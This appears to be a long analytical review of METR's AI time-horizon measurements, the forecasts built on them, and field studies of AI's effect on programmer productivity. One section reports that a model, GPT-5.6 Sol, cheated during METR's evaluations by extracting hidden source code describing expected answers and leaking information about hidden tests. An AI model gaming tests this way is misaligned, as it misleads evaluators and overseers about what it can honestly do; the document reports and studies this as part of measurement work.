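Setting aside failed attempts has the opposite effect. Suppose two skilled people finish a task in two hours and a third gives up after ten. Under METR's method, the task's length is two hours because the failed attempt isn't counted. Kwa defends this by saying that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty.

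*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much these choices matter. Taking failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent timing error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that multiplies all the task lengths by the same factor changes every horizon by that factor, so it doesn't affect the doubling time.

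A bias that grows with task length would change the steepness of the trend. For example, if METR gave the harder tasks to its stronger contractors, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the chart would understate recent progress. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the data.

### Too few long tasks

A test can measure a model's time horizon only if it includes tasks the model can do and tasks it can't. Models now pass most of METR's suite, so the estimate for a leading model depends on a small number of long tasks. After METR expanded the suite in January 2026, the suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Only five of them had human timings, and the lengths of the other 26 were estimates.

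METR's published uncertainty is wide. For Claude Opus 4.6, the interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, which quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The interval accounts for chance in which tasks are in the suite, but it treats the human time for each task as exact. ErnestScribbler found that allowing for uncertainty in those times makes the intervals 14% wider.

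One of Barry's checks shows that a few tasks can largely determine a model's measured horizon. Without the 34 public tasks, about 15% of the suite, the horizon of Opus 4.6 falls from 12 hours to just over 7. Nearly all of the drop comes from the five RE-Bench tasks, which are AI research problems. Opus 4.6 passed every run of one of these tasks, which Opus 4.5 had failed every time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the tasks, which would have been an obvious explanation, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 was also unusually good at similar optimisation problems elsewhere. Barry suspects that the model's strength on these tasks is real and that the suite is too small to average it out.

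A critic in the discussion of *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) argued that there was too little data for reliable conclusions and questioned the use of a logistic curve. A METR employee, speaking personally, replied that many other curves fit about as well and still produce exponential growth. This is a good answer about the curve, but it doesn't address the shortage of long tasks, which would affect any curve.

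### Tidy tasks and the 50% bar

Witkin also considers the tasks unrealistic, drawing on METR's own list of ways they differ from real work. A program scores the results, so the tasks can't require much judgement about what a good result would be. The AI works alone, so it never has to negotiate or coordinate. Few tasks limit the resources it can use, and a single mistake rarely has severe consequences. He concludes that the chart "tells us almost nothing" about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers.

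METR agrees with much of this. It calls its tasks "cleaner" than paid work, and found that AI agents did worse on its messier tasks and much worse when people judged the work as a whole. Kwa adds that laboratories train their models extensively on problems a computer can mark, so a suite of such problems will tend to overstate the models' ability. This matters less when comparing an old model with a new one, since both are tested on the same tasks. But if training improves performance on clean tasks faster than on messy ones, the horizon will increasingly overstate practical ability. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from company data that it already does.

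Marcus praises the care that went into the tasks but says the chart rests on "a flawed premise", because it equates difficulty with the time a person needs. The two don't always match, since multiplying two ten-digit numbers takes a person several minutes and a calculator almost no time. But Nguyen and Fithian found that on METR's own suite, human time predicts difficulty for AI well, except on tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes. Marcus's objection is stronger outside the suite. METR found little correlation between human time and AI success on tasks that involve understanding video. On a set of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that the price of a job, which should roughly reflect the hours it takes, did not predict whether a model would succeed.

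He also objects to the 50% bar, since few employers would keep an accountant who got half of the tax returns wrong. Kwa accepts that a given time horizon does not mean people can hand all shorter tasks to the AI, and that some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. METR uses 50% because measuring high reliability would take many more tasks and be very sensitive to broken ones. It also argues that the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar, so the trend at higher levels should be similar too.

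That last argument has a weakness because, as Kwa acknowledges, the 50% and 80% horizons are not independent measurements. Both come from one curve with only two adjustable numbers. In the version of the curve that Barry found most accurate, where all models share a slope, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon. The two horizons would then show the same trend regardless of how reliability changed.

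### How METR's revisions changed the horizons

METR has revised its instrument while using it. In January 2026 it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, which took the suite from 170 tasks to 228. Many of the old tasks had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or loopholes. METR also moved to different testing software, which it says had a relatively small effect. It then estimated the horizons of 14 models again, including these:

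| Model | Original suite (minutes) | New suite (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Although the models were the same, GPT-5's horizon was 26 times that of the first GPT-4 on the original suite and 61 times on the new one. Most of the new estimates lie within the old margins of error, but they shifted systematically, down for older models and up for newer ones, which made progress since 2023 look faster. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. It had no strict rule for choosing them, and says the new suite therefore measures a slightly different quantity.

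On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting software, which had penalized steep slopes and so made every curve slightly too flat. For strong models, a flatter curve raises the 50% horizon, which is also how failures on very short tasks raise it. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones. This partly offset the January revision. Because of the correction alone, a model's April figure can be up to 20% lower than the January figure for an equally able model.

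### GPT-5.6 Sol and the runs that broke the rules

A decision about scoring caused an even larger change. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run on the same simple harness (METR, 2026). METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, its intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests.

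| How METR counts the cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap of more than four and a half doublings. The January and March revisions were small by comparison.

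None of the three rules measures how long a task the model can complete honestly. If a run that cheats counts as a failure, the horizon may be too short, because the model might have solved the task had it tried. If it counts as a success, the model gets credit for finding the answer without solving the task. Excluding these runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for a strong model. METR says that none of the figures is a robust measurement. It judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied.

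METR believes that the harness prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often the model cheats, so a clearer instruction might have changed the measured horizon without any change in ability. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication. METR says that it did not change its conclusions or tone in response, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

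### Above 16 hours

On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that "measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite". The chart extends past 16 hours, but very few tasks constrain the fitted curve there. Two of the three figures for Sol are well above this limit, and the interval for the third crosses it. A report that a model has a horizon of 20 or 40 hours on this suite therefore supports only the claim that its horizon is too long for the suite to measure reliably.

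METR published its newest assessment on 20 November. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), relaying an account in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that the update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding. METR's researchers scored new AI tests that the models had designed and considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

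The additions respond to two of the main criticisms. Longer tasks include some that strong models fail, and fitting a curve requires some failures. Open-ended tasks are closer to ordinary research than problems a program can mark. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has been sceptical of predictions of very rapid change, welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations.

Both kinds of task are also harder to calibrate. Timing several professionals on a job that lasts weeks is expensive, and METR had timings for only five of its 31 long tasks, even though the longest took less than 30 hours. If experts have to estimate most of the new lengths, errors in their estimates could distort the trend where forecasters want to extend it. Nguyen and Fithian also warn that difficulty may not keep rising steadily with human time beyond the present range. If difficulty levelled off again among the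 longer tasks, horizons would jump after a modest gain in ability, and if it rose steeply, they would stall while the models were still improving.

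## From a measured trend to a date

METR's horizons give a forecaster a starting point. To get a date, she also needs a growth rate, a curve for how that rate will change, and a level at which to stop extrapolating. Each choice can move the date by months or years, even when forecasters use the same data.

### Where the trend starts

METR fitted exponential trends to its January 2026 data over three periods. The table uses each doubling time to calculate how long the horizon would take to grow from 16 hours, the longest METR considers reliable, to 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work. That growth is almost exactly seven doublings.

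| Models released since | Doubling time | From 16 to 2,000 hours | Date, counting from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.7 years | early 2030 |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 2.5 years | late 2028 |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 1.7 years | early 2028 |

These dates assume that the trend continues and that a horizon means the same thing at 2,000 hours as at two hours. Nobody has tested the second assumption, since METR's January suite has no task longer than 30 hours. A 2,000-hour task is also hard to define. METR counts something as one task only if people can't easily split it into independent parts, so 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems are not a 1,000-hour task.

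The choice of period matters more than most measurement errors. ErnestScribbler's reanalyses of the human timings moved the doubling time by less than 10%, but starting the trend in 2024 instead of 2019 shortens it by 55%. Allowing for sampling error, the 2.5 years in the middle row becomes a range of 2.0 to 3.1 years, which is narrower than the gap between the top and bottom rows.

Measuring the trend over a short period can even reverse the finding. On the new suite, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a horizon of 3.5 minutes and the November version 3.6. A forecaster with only those two models would have calculated a doubling time of about 16 years and concluded that progress had nearly stopped. The two models are also poor starting points for a longer trend. A line from the March version to GPT-5, released in August 2025, gives a doubling time of 148 days, but starting from the November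 version gives 109 days.

A long period includes more models, so a single unusual one has less influence. A recent period is better if developers have changed how they build models, as they did in September 2024, when OpenAI released its first model trained to reason at length before answering. But an analyst may start the trend wherever the line happens to steepen. METR can partly answer this suspicion, because *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) had already noted that the seven-month trend might have accelerated since 2024. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then found that three models released later, Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, continued the faster trend.

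In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, based her forecast mostly on the long trend, which implied a horizon of just under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median to 24 hours in case the recent trend was right. The 88.6-day doubling time would have implied more than 100 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecast much too conservative. She also warned that METR's estimate was very noisy.

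### Exponential or S-shaped growth

An exponential trend never slows, but most technologies eventually do. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's data support a plateau about as well as continued growth. They took the 15 leading models from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November 2025, and fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

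horizon = *γ* ÷ (1 + *e*^(−(*a* × date + *b*)))

Here *γ* is the ceiling, *a* sets the steepness and *b* shifts the curve earlier or later. Growth looks exponential at first. The horizon gains the most hours per month at the inflection point, when it is half the ceiling, and then the curve flattens.

The best fit put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, already in the past. On METR's original suite, o3 (released that April) had a horizon of 94 minutes, and GPT-5 (released that August) had a horizon of 138 minutes. Doubling those figures suggests a fitted ceiling of roughly 3 to 4.5 hours.

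The sigmoid's mean squared error was 27.37, against 339.93 for METR's exponential. In other words, the sigmoid typically missed by about 5 minutes and the exponential by about 18. This looks decisive, but Ge and colleagues chose the sigmoid that minimised errors in minutes, while METR chose the exponential that minimised errors in the logarithm of minutes. Two invented errors show how much that matters:

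| Measured horizon | Curve's value | Squared error in minutes | Squared error in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 8 minutes | 16 | 1 |
| 160 minutes | 170 minutes | 100 | 0.008 |

The second error is about six times as large as the first in minutes, but trivial in doublings. A curve fitted to minutes therefore follows the newest models closely and can be far off, in proportion, for the older ones. A curve fitted to logarithms treats a doubling in 2020 the same as a doubling in 2025. METR's exponential was fitted to logarithms but compared with the sigmoid on error in minutes, which put it at a disadvantage, and the sigmoid also had an extra adjustable parameter. Ge and colleagues themselves say that the comparison isn't fair.

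Later models provide a better test, and their time horizons did not level off where the simple sigmoid predicted. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 289 minutes on the original suite, slightly above the range for the ceiling. Its estimate for Opus 4.6, on the new suite, was about 12 hours. Even if the new suite inflated that figure by 55%, as it did for GPT-5, the horizon would be nearly eight hours.

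Ge and colleagues also propose a second model, which multiplies two sigmoids, one for a model's basic abilities and one for reasoning. They prove that a product of several such curves can grow exponentially for a long time if each new technology starts improving quickly as an older one levels off. Without new technology, growth slows and then stops. This second model puts the inflection point for reasoning in June 2026 and diverges from METR's exponential only after July 2026. METR's old suite has too few long tasks to test this model. The November update is evidence against an early plateau, since Newsroom America reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

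Ge and colleagues wanted to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, and they consider continued exponential growth plausible too, so the failure of one fitted ceiling doesn't refute them. METR rejects S-shaped curves partly because small changes in early data can produce very different ceilings, which explains why this one failed. For the same reason, a real ceiling could be undetectable in the data until growth was already close to it.

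### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Forecasters can avoid METR's shortage of long tasks by using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which joins many benchmarks into one scale. Like the reanalysis by Nguyen and Fithian, it uses item-response theory. In its basic form, a model's expected score on a benchmark is:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*s* × (*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *s* is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores. Two models don't need to have taken all the same tests to be compared. If an old model took an easy test and a medium one, and a new model took the medium test and a hard one, the medium test links them. Researchers can therefore drop a saturated benchmark without ending the series.

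The size of a point on the index is arbitrary, because doubling every *C* and *D* and halving every *s* would leave the predicted scores unchanged. Epoch fixes the scale by assigning set values to two models, much as the Celsius scale does with the freezing and boiling points of water. Naam reports a rule of thumb that gives the points some practical meaning. Among the models METR tested, about five points corresponded to a doubling of the 80% horizon.

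Epoch estimated that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. METR found a similar change, at a later date, in an index that Anthropic keeps for its own models. That index rose about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. If the rule of thumb also applies to Anthropic's index, the doubling time of the 80% horizon would fall from four months to about two.

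To say that progress became "faster" is to assume that a point represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. An invented system that works through a long task in steps, with independent errors, shows why this is a real choice:

| Errors per step | Accuracy per step | Steps it can complete half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 69 |
| 0.5% | 99.5% | 138 |
| 0.25% | 99.75% | 277 |

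If each row is one year's model, accuracy rises more slowly each year, by half a point and then by a quarter, while the number of steps rises faster, by 69 and then by 139. Progress is steady when measured in doublings of task length. All three descriptions are correct, and the best model is the same under each.

Item-response theory sets its scale by assuming the shape of the curve between capability and score. If that assumption is wrong for very hard benchmarks, a point at the top of the scale may be larger or smaller than one lower down. METR tested how much this matters for Anthropic's index by trying other assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks. Its main estimate was that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under the other assumptions, the figure ranged from 1.1, almost no change, to 2.9. The 95% interval does not include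 1.1, so a reader who considered only sampling error would be too confident that progress sped up.

The measured rate also depends on the period and the models chosen. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's caution that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look like an acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could show a single jump at Claude Mythos with no lasting change in the rate, but he thinks the unreleased models METR saw at Anthropic rule this out. Including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

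### The horizon of an automated coder

To get a date from a trend, a forecaster must choose the level that the trend has to reach. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, chose the "automated coder" milestone, which is reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In its model, the group at first converted this milestone into an 80% time horizon.

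In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, cut his estimate of the horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one because he found Opus 4.6 impressive. He also shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and his colleague Eli Lifland shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

The effects of the two changes can be calculated separately. The 80% horizon of Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was a little over an hour. If a year is 2,000 working hours, going from one hour to three years takes about 12.5 doublings, and going from one hour to one year takes about 11.

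| Required horizon | Doubling time | Wait from February 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 5.5 months | 69 months | late 2031 |
| 1 year | 5.5 months | 60 months | early 2031 |
| 1 year | 4 months | 44 months | late 2029 |

The shorter doubling time moves the date almost twice as far as the lower requirement does. The dates under the unchanged and fully revised assumptions are both later than Kokotajlo's own medians, because his model allows horizons to grow faster than exponentially and AI to speed up AI research.

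The required horizon is harder to defend than the doubling time, which comes from measurements, however noisy. Nobody has observed an automated coder and measured its horizon. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledged that it is unclear what horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They now prefer to extrapolate "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. Because an uplift of 1 means no speed-up, they assume that the excess over 1 doubles at a regular rate, so an uplift of 1.5 would become 2, then 3, then 5. Uplift is closer to what the milestone is about, but someone still has to judge how much of it would make the human engineers dispensable.

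### When each doubling takes less time than the last

The model's other assumption is that growth is faster than exponential. One argument for this is that a worker who can manage a one-year project needs few new skills to manage a two-year one, whereas going from one hour to two may require learning to plan. Another is that a system that corrected its own mistakes better than people do might be able to handle tasks of any length. The steepening of METR's trend since 2019 also fits such growth, but it fits a one-time gain from reasoning just as well.

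Suppose that the first doubling takes *d* months and that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Then:

months for *n* doublings = 10 × *d* × (1 − 0.9^*n*)

With *d* at four months, 11 doublings take 27 months instead of 44. The total can never exceed 40 months, because by then the horizon is infinite. The forecast therefore becomes insensitive to measurements that ought to matter. Tripling the required horizon adds about two months, compared with six under ordinary exponential growth. Starting from a horizon of one minute instead of one hour adds only six months, compared with two years.

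The date then depends mostly on *d* and on the 10%, and no existing data determine the 10% well. If each doubling took 5% less time than the one before, rather than 10% less, the 11 doublings would take nearly three years instead of 27 months. The blogger titotal made this kind of objection in a 2025 critique of the model behind *AI 2027*. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in August 2026 that people strongly disagree about the extent to which growth will be faster than exponential, and that this can lead to "vastly different predictions". The disagreement was one of their reasons for looking beyond time horizons.

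### *AI 2027* and what happened

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes events month by month, so readers can compare it with what happened. In August 2025, commenters under tdo's *tdko's Shortform* (2025) pointed out that GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, while the scenario's faster-than-exponential line reached four hours by the end of the year. The year's best 80% horizon on METR's original suite was about 32 minutes, from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so the line was between seven and eight times too high.

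When growth is fast, a large error in the predicted level can mean only a small error in timing. By May 2026 the best 80% horizon was between three and four hours, so the scenario was roughly half a year early.

The scenario also had AI scoring 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2025, but the best actual score by then was about 75%. Many of the benchmark's tasks were broken, which may explain part of the gap.

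By late 2026, whether AI progress was behind or ahead of the scenario depended on the measure used. Naam notes that the scenario's forecasters had expected AI to be completing software tasks that take people months by then. Benjamin Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's index puts the best models at 30 to 40 hours, well short of one working month. But Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI is speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7, which is five months ahead of the scenario. Both comparisons can be right, because the scenario assumed a link between time horizons and research speed that may not hold. The scenario may have overestimated the horizons needed for this much speedup, or the estimate of 1.7 may be too high.

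### The move to 2027

The 1.7 comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. A rate of 1.9 is 0.9 above the baseline of 1, and 80% of that 0.9 is about 0.7, which gives a rate of 1.7 from AI alone. Kokotajlo made the most aggressive of the project's August forecasts, which put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

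On 10 November the project announced that all its forecasters now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. At that point a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team in the world without AI. Lifland's own median had been around 2030, as Mowshowitz recounts. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would exist before 2028. Several methods gave similar dates:

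| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate at which AI's research judgement improves | July or September 2027 |
| Extend self-reported uplift exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the full model's simulated futures in which the speed-up reaches 1.7 by November 2026 | February 2027 |

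The methods aren't independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. They draw on overlapping evidence about the same few companies, much of it from Anthropic or from employees' own estimates. An error in the recent rate would move several of the dates together.

The last method, filtering, also keeps the structure of a model in which something is probably wrong, because the model gave less than a 4% chance to an outcome that happened. Filtering discards more than 96 of every 100 simulated futures, so the dates come from an unusual minority of runs in which growth was already very fast. When the project also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the forecast moved later. Lifland and colleagues looked for the model's mistake but reached no strong conclusion.

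The size of the update depends heavily on one uncertain estimate. METR would not be surprised by a true acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If it is 1.3 times and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the speed-up from AI is only about 1.2 times. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for this year, so that figure would have surprised few people and given little reason to bring forecasts forward by years. If the acceleration is 3 times, the same share gives a speed-up of 2.6 times, and even the new dates may be too late. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't narrow the range themselves.

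Mowshowitz thinks the forecasters were right to move their dates earlier but should have done so months before, and he asks why those dates are so sensitive to the exact points on one graph. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher existed by the end of 2028, even if no one tried to slow AI development.

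## Whether test scores predict useful work

Forecasts based on benchmark scores or time horizons assume that systems that do better on tests will also do more useful work. Psychologists use the term ecological validity for how well a test reflects real conditions. Bean and colleagues argue that we learn too little about what matters from AI benchmarks, because scores keep improving while real-world applications are much less effective. Checking whether better scores lead to more useful work requires studies of people at work, and the most detailed ones are of programmers.

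### Programmers who were slower than they thought

In early 2025, AI slowed down a group of experienced programmers who believed it was speeding them up. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, describe a METR trial with 16 developers of large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help to improve. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average. They completed 246 real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. METR measured:

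change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without it) − 1

Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut the time their tasks took by 24%, and afterwards they estimated a 20% reduction. In fact, AI increased the time by 19%, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%, so a task that would have taken two hours without AI took about two hours and 23 minutes. Outside experts' forecasts were further off than the developers', with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine learning specialists 38%.

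A different measure could easily have reversed the result. On tasks where they could use AI, the developers wrote 47% more lines of code relative to the time they had forecast. Dividing 1.47 by 1.19 gives about 1.24, so someone who counted lines per hour would have concluded that AI made the developers roughly a quarter more productive. METR avoided this by having the developers define each task before the coin toss and then timing it.

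Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, they already knew their projects very well, and the projects were large and complex. The AI was unreliable, with developers accepting fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and it had no access to knowledge they had never written down. Several of these causes would matter less for a programmer starting a small project from scratch, so the trial is not evidence that AI slowed programmers in general, even in 2025.

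METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code. It involved 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). Task time changed by −18% for the ten developers who returned from the first trial, with an interval from −38% to +9%, and by −4% for the 47 new developers, with an interval from −15% to +9%. Both estimates suggest a speed-up, but both intervals include zero.

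METR considers these figures unreliable because the developers who benefited most from AI were the least willing to risk working without it. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people more selective. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

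An experiment can miss much of AI's benefit if developers hold back tasks on which it helps. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six, so it saves her four hours out of 20, or 20%. If she holds back three of the four tasks on which AI helps, the experiment includes seven tasks and shows a saving of one hour out of 14, or 7%. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis meant to correct for missing tasks and missing developers, estimated a speed-up of about 20%, compared with 6% in METR's overall results. It used assumptions deliberately chosen to favour a high figure. Selection could therefore hide most of the benefit, but on those assumptions the corrected speed-up was still well short of a doubling.

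### Passing the tests and satisfying the maintainers

The slowdown surprised METR partly because the best models of early 2025 could solve 40% to 52% of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified without help. That benchmark counts a solution as correct if it passes automatic tests. In a real project, a programmer submits a proposed change to the code, called a pull request, and a maintainer decides whether to merge it.

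METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 pull requests by AI and 47 human solutions that the projects had accepted in the past, without telling them which were which. The AI pull requests came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers would have merged only 68% of the human solutions, so METR treats 68% as full marks. A model whose work they would merge 34% of the time therefore scores 50%.

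Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI solutions that passed the tests. The models scored about 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged their solutions than when the automatic grader did. Some of the rejected solutions were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke different parts of the code or did not fix the problem at all.

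METR assumed that maintainers would reject anything that failed the tests. OpenAI audited the same benchmark and found many tests that reject correct solutions, which casts some doubt on this assumption. OpenAI explains that programmers write such tests to check one specific change, not every valid way of making it. But when METR had maintainers look at 31 failed solutions to 27 problems, they found a wrongly rejected solution for only one problem. OpenAI audited only tasks that its model often failed, so both findings can be right. METR's gap may be a little too large, but strict tests are unlikely to account for most of it.

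A constant gap between the automatic scores and the maintainers' scores would not matter much to a forecaster, since both would rise at the same rate. A growing gap would mean that benchmarks exaggerate the speed of progress. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic ones, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR kept only the models that led the field at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. So there is good evidence of a gap, but hardly any about whether it is growing or shrinking. The models also had only one attempt and could not revise a pull request after a maintainer's comments, as a human can.

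### A company that doubled its pull requests

Gains were much larger at a company that tried hard to achieve them. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of its developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, a period that includes the release of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The monthly average rose from 21.2 pull requests per active developer in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline.

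That figure includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use it with the change over the same months among developers whose use stayed the same. For example, if a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30 while the comparison group goes from 20 to 24, the effect is 1.5 ÷ 1.2, or 1.25 times. Their main estimate is 1.46 times. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who have not yet adopted AI, give 1.14 and 1.18 times, neither clearly different from no effect. He and colleagues think these methods understate a benefit that grows with use. Estimates from this one company's records still range from 1.14 to 2.09 times, depending on how much of the general rise is attributed to AI.

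Developers who want to meet a target for pull requests can split their work into smaller pieces. He et al. found little sign of this. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and most of the gain came gradually after each person began using AI, not when the target was announced. Bug fixes per developer rose to 2.6 times their earlier level, faster than pull requests overall. This could mean that engineers were fixing old bugs or that the new code had more bugs.

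Code reviewers had to check the extra work. Pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the company handed much of the reviewing to AI. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, so quality did not suddenly collapse. But reversals don't capture code that works today and is hard to maintain in two years. A count of pull requests also leaves out spending on Claude Code, which rose more than tenfold per pull request between July 2025 and April 2026.

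### From code to released software

A pull request is still a step on the way to a product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured several steps at once for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub between 2022 and 2026. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, since many apparent non-adopters in the same week might have been using AI privately. For developers who had adopted every kind of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised, activity rose as follows:

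| Measure | Level after adoption (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 |

The same developers could be described as 180% more productive if measured by commits, or 30% more productive if measured by releases. Part of the difference is that the amount of work a line of code represents varies. An agent can write 500 lines where a person would have written 50, and the program may do no more.

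Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern mainly to bottlenecks. People still have to decide what to build, review the code and prepare the release, and faster typing does not help them do so. Economists describe how well one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, and Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that the two are poor substitutes. A simplified version of their model, with equal weights chosen only for illustration, is:

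output = (½ × *A*⁻³ + ½ × *H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

*A* is the amount of code, *H* is the human effort on the later steps, and both start at 1. The power of −3 comes from 1 − 1 ÷ 0.25. If AI doubles the code and human effort stays the same, output rises by 21%. If AI produces ten times as much code, output rises by 26%, and an unlimited amount would raise it by about the same. If *A* and *H* both double, output doubles.

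The limit therefore holds only while people do the later steps at their old pace. The company that He and colleagues studied was already automating review, one of the bottlenecks. If automated reviews are good enough, releases could quickly catch up with code, and a forecaster who extrapolated the 30% figure linearly would be too cautious. If the reviews miss serious faults, repairs will slow releases later.

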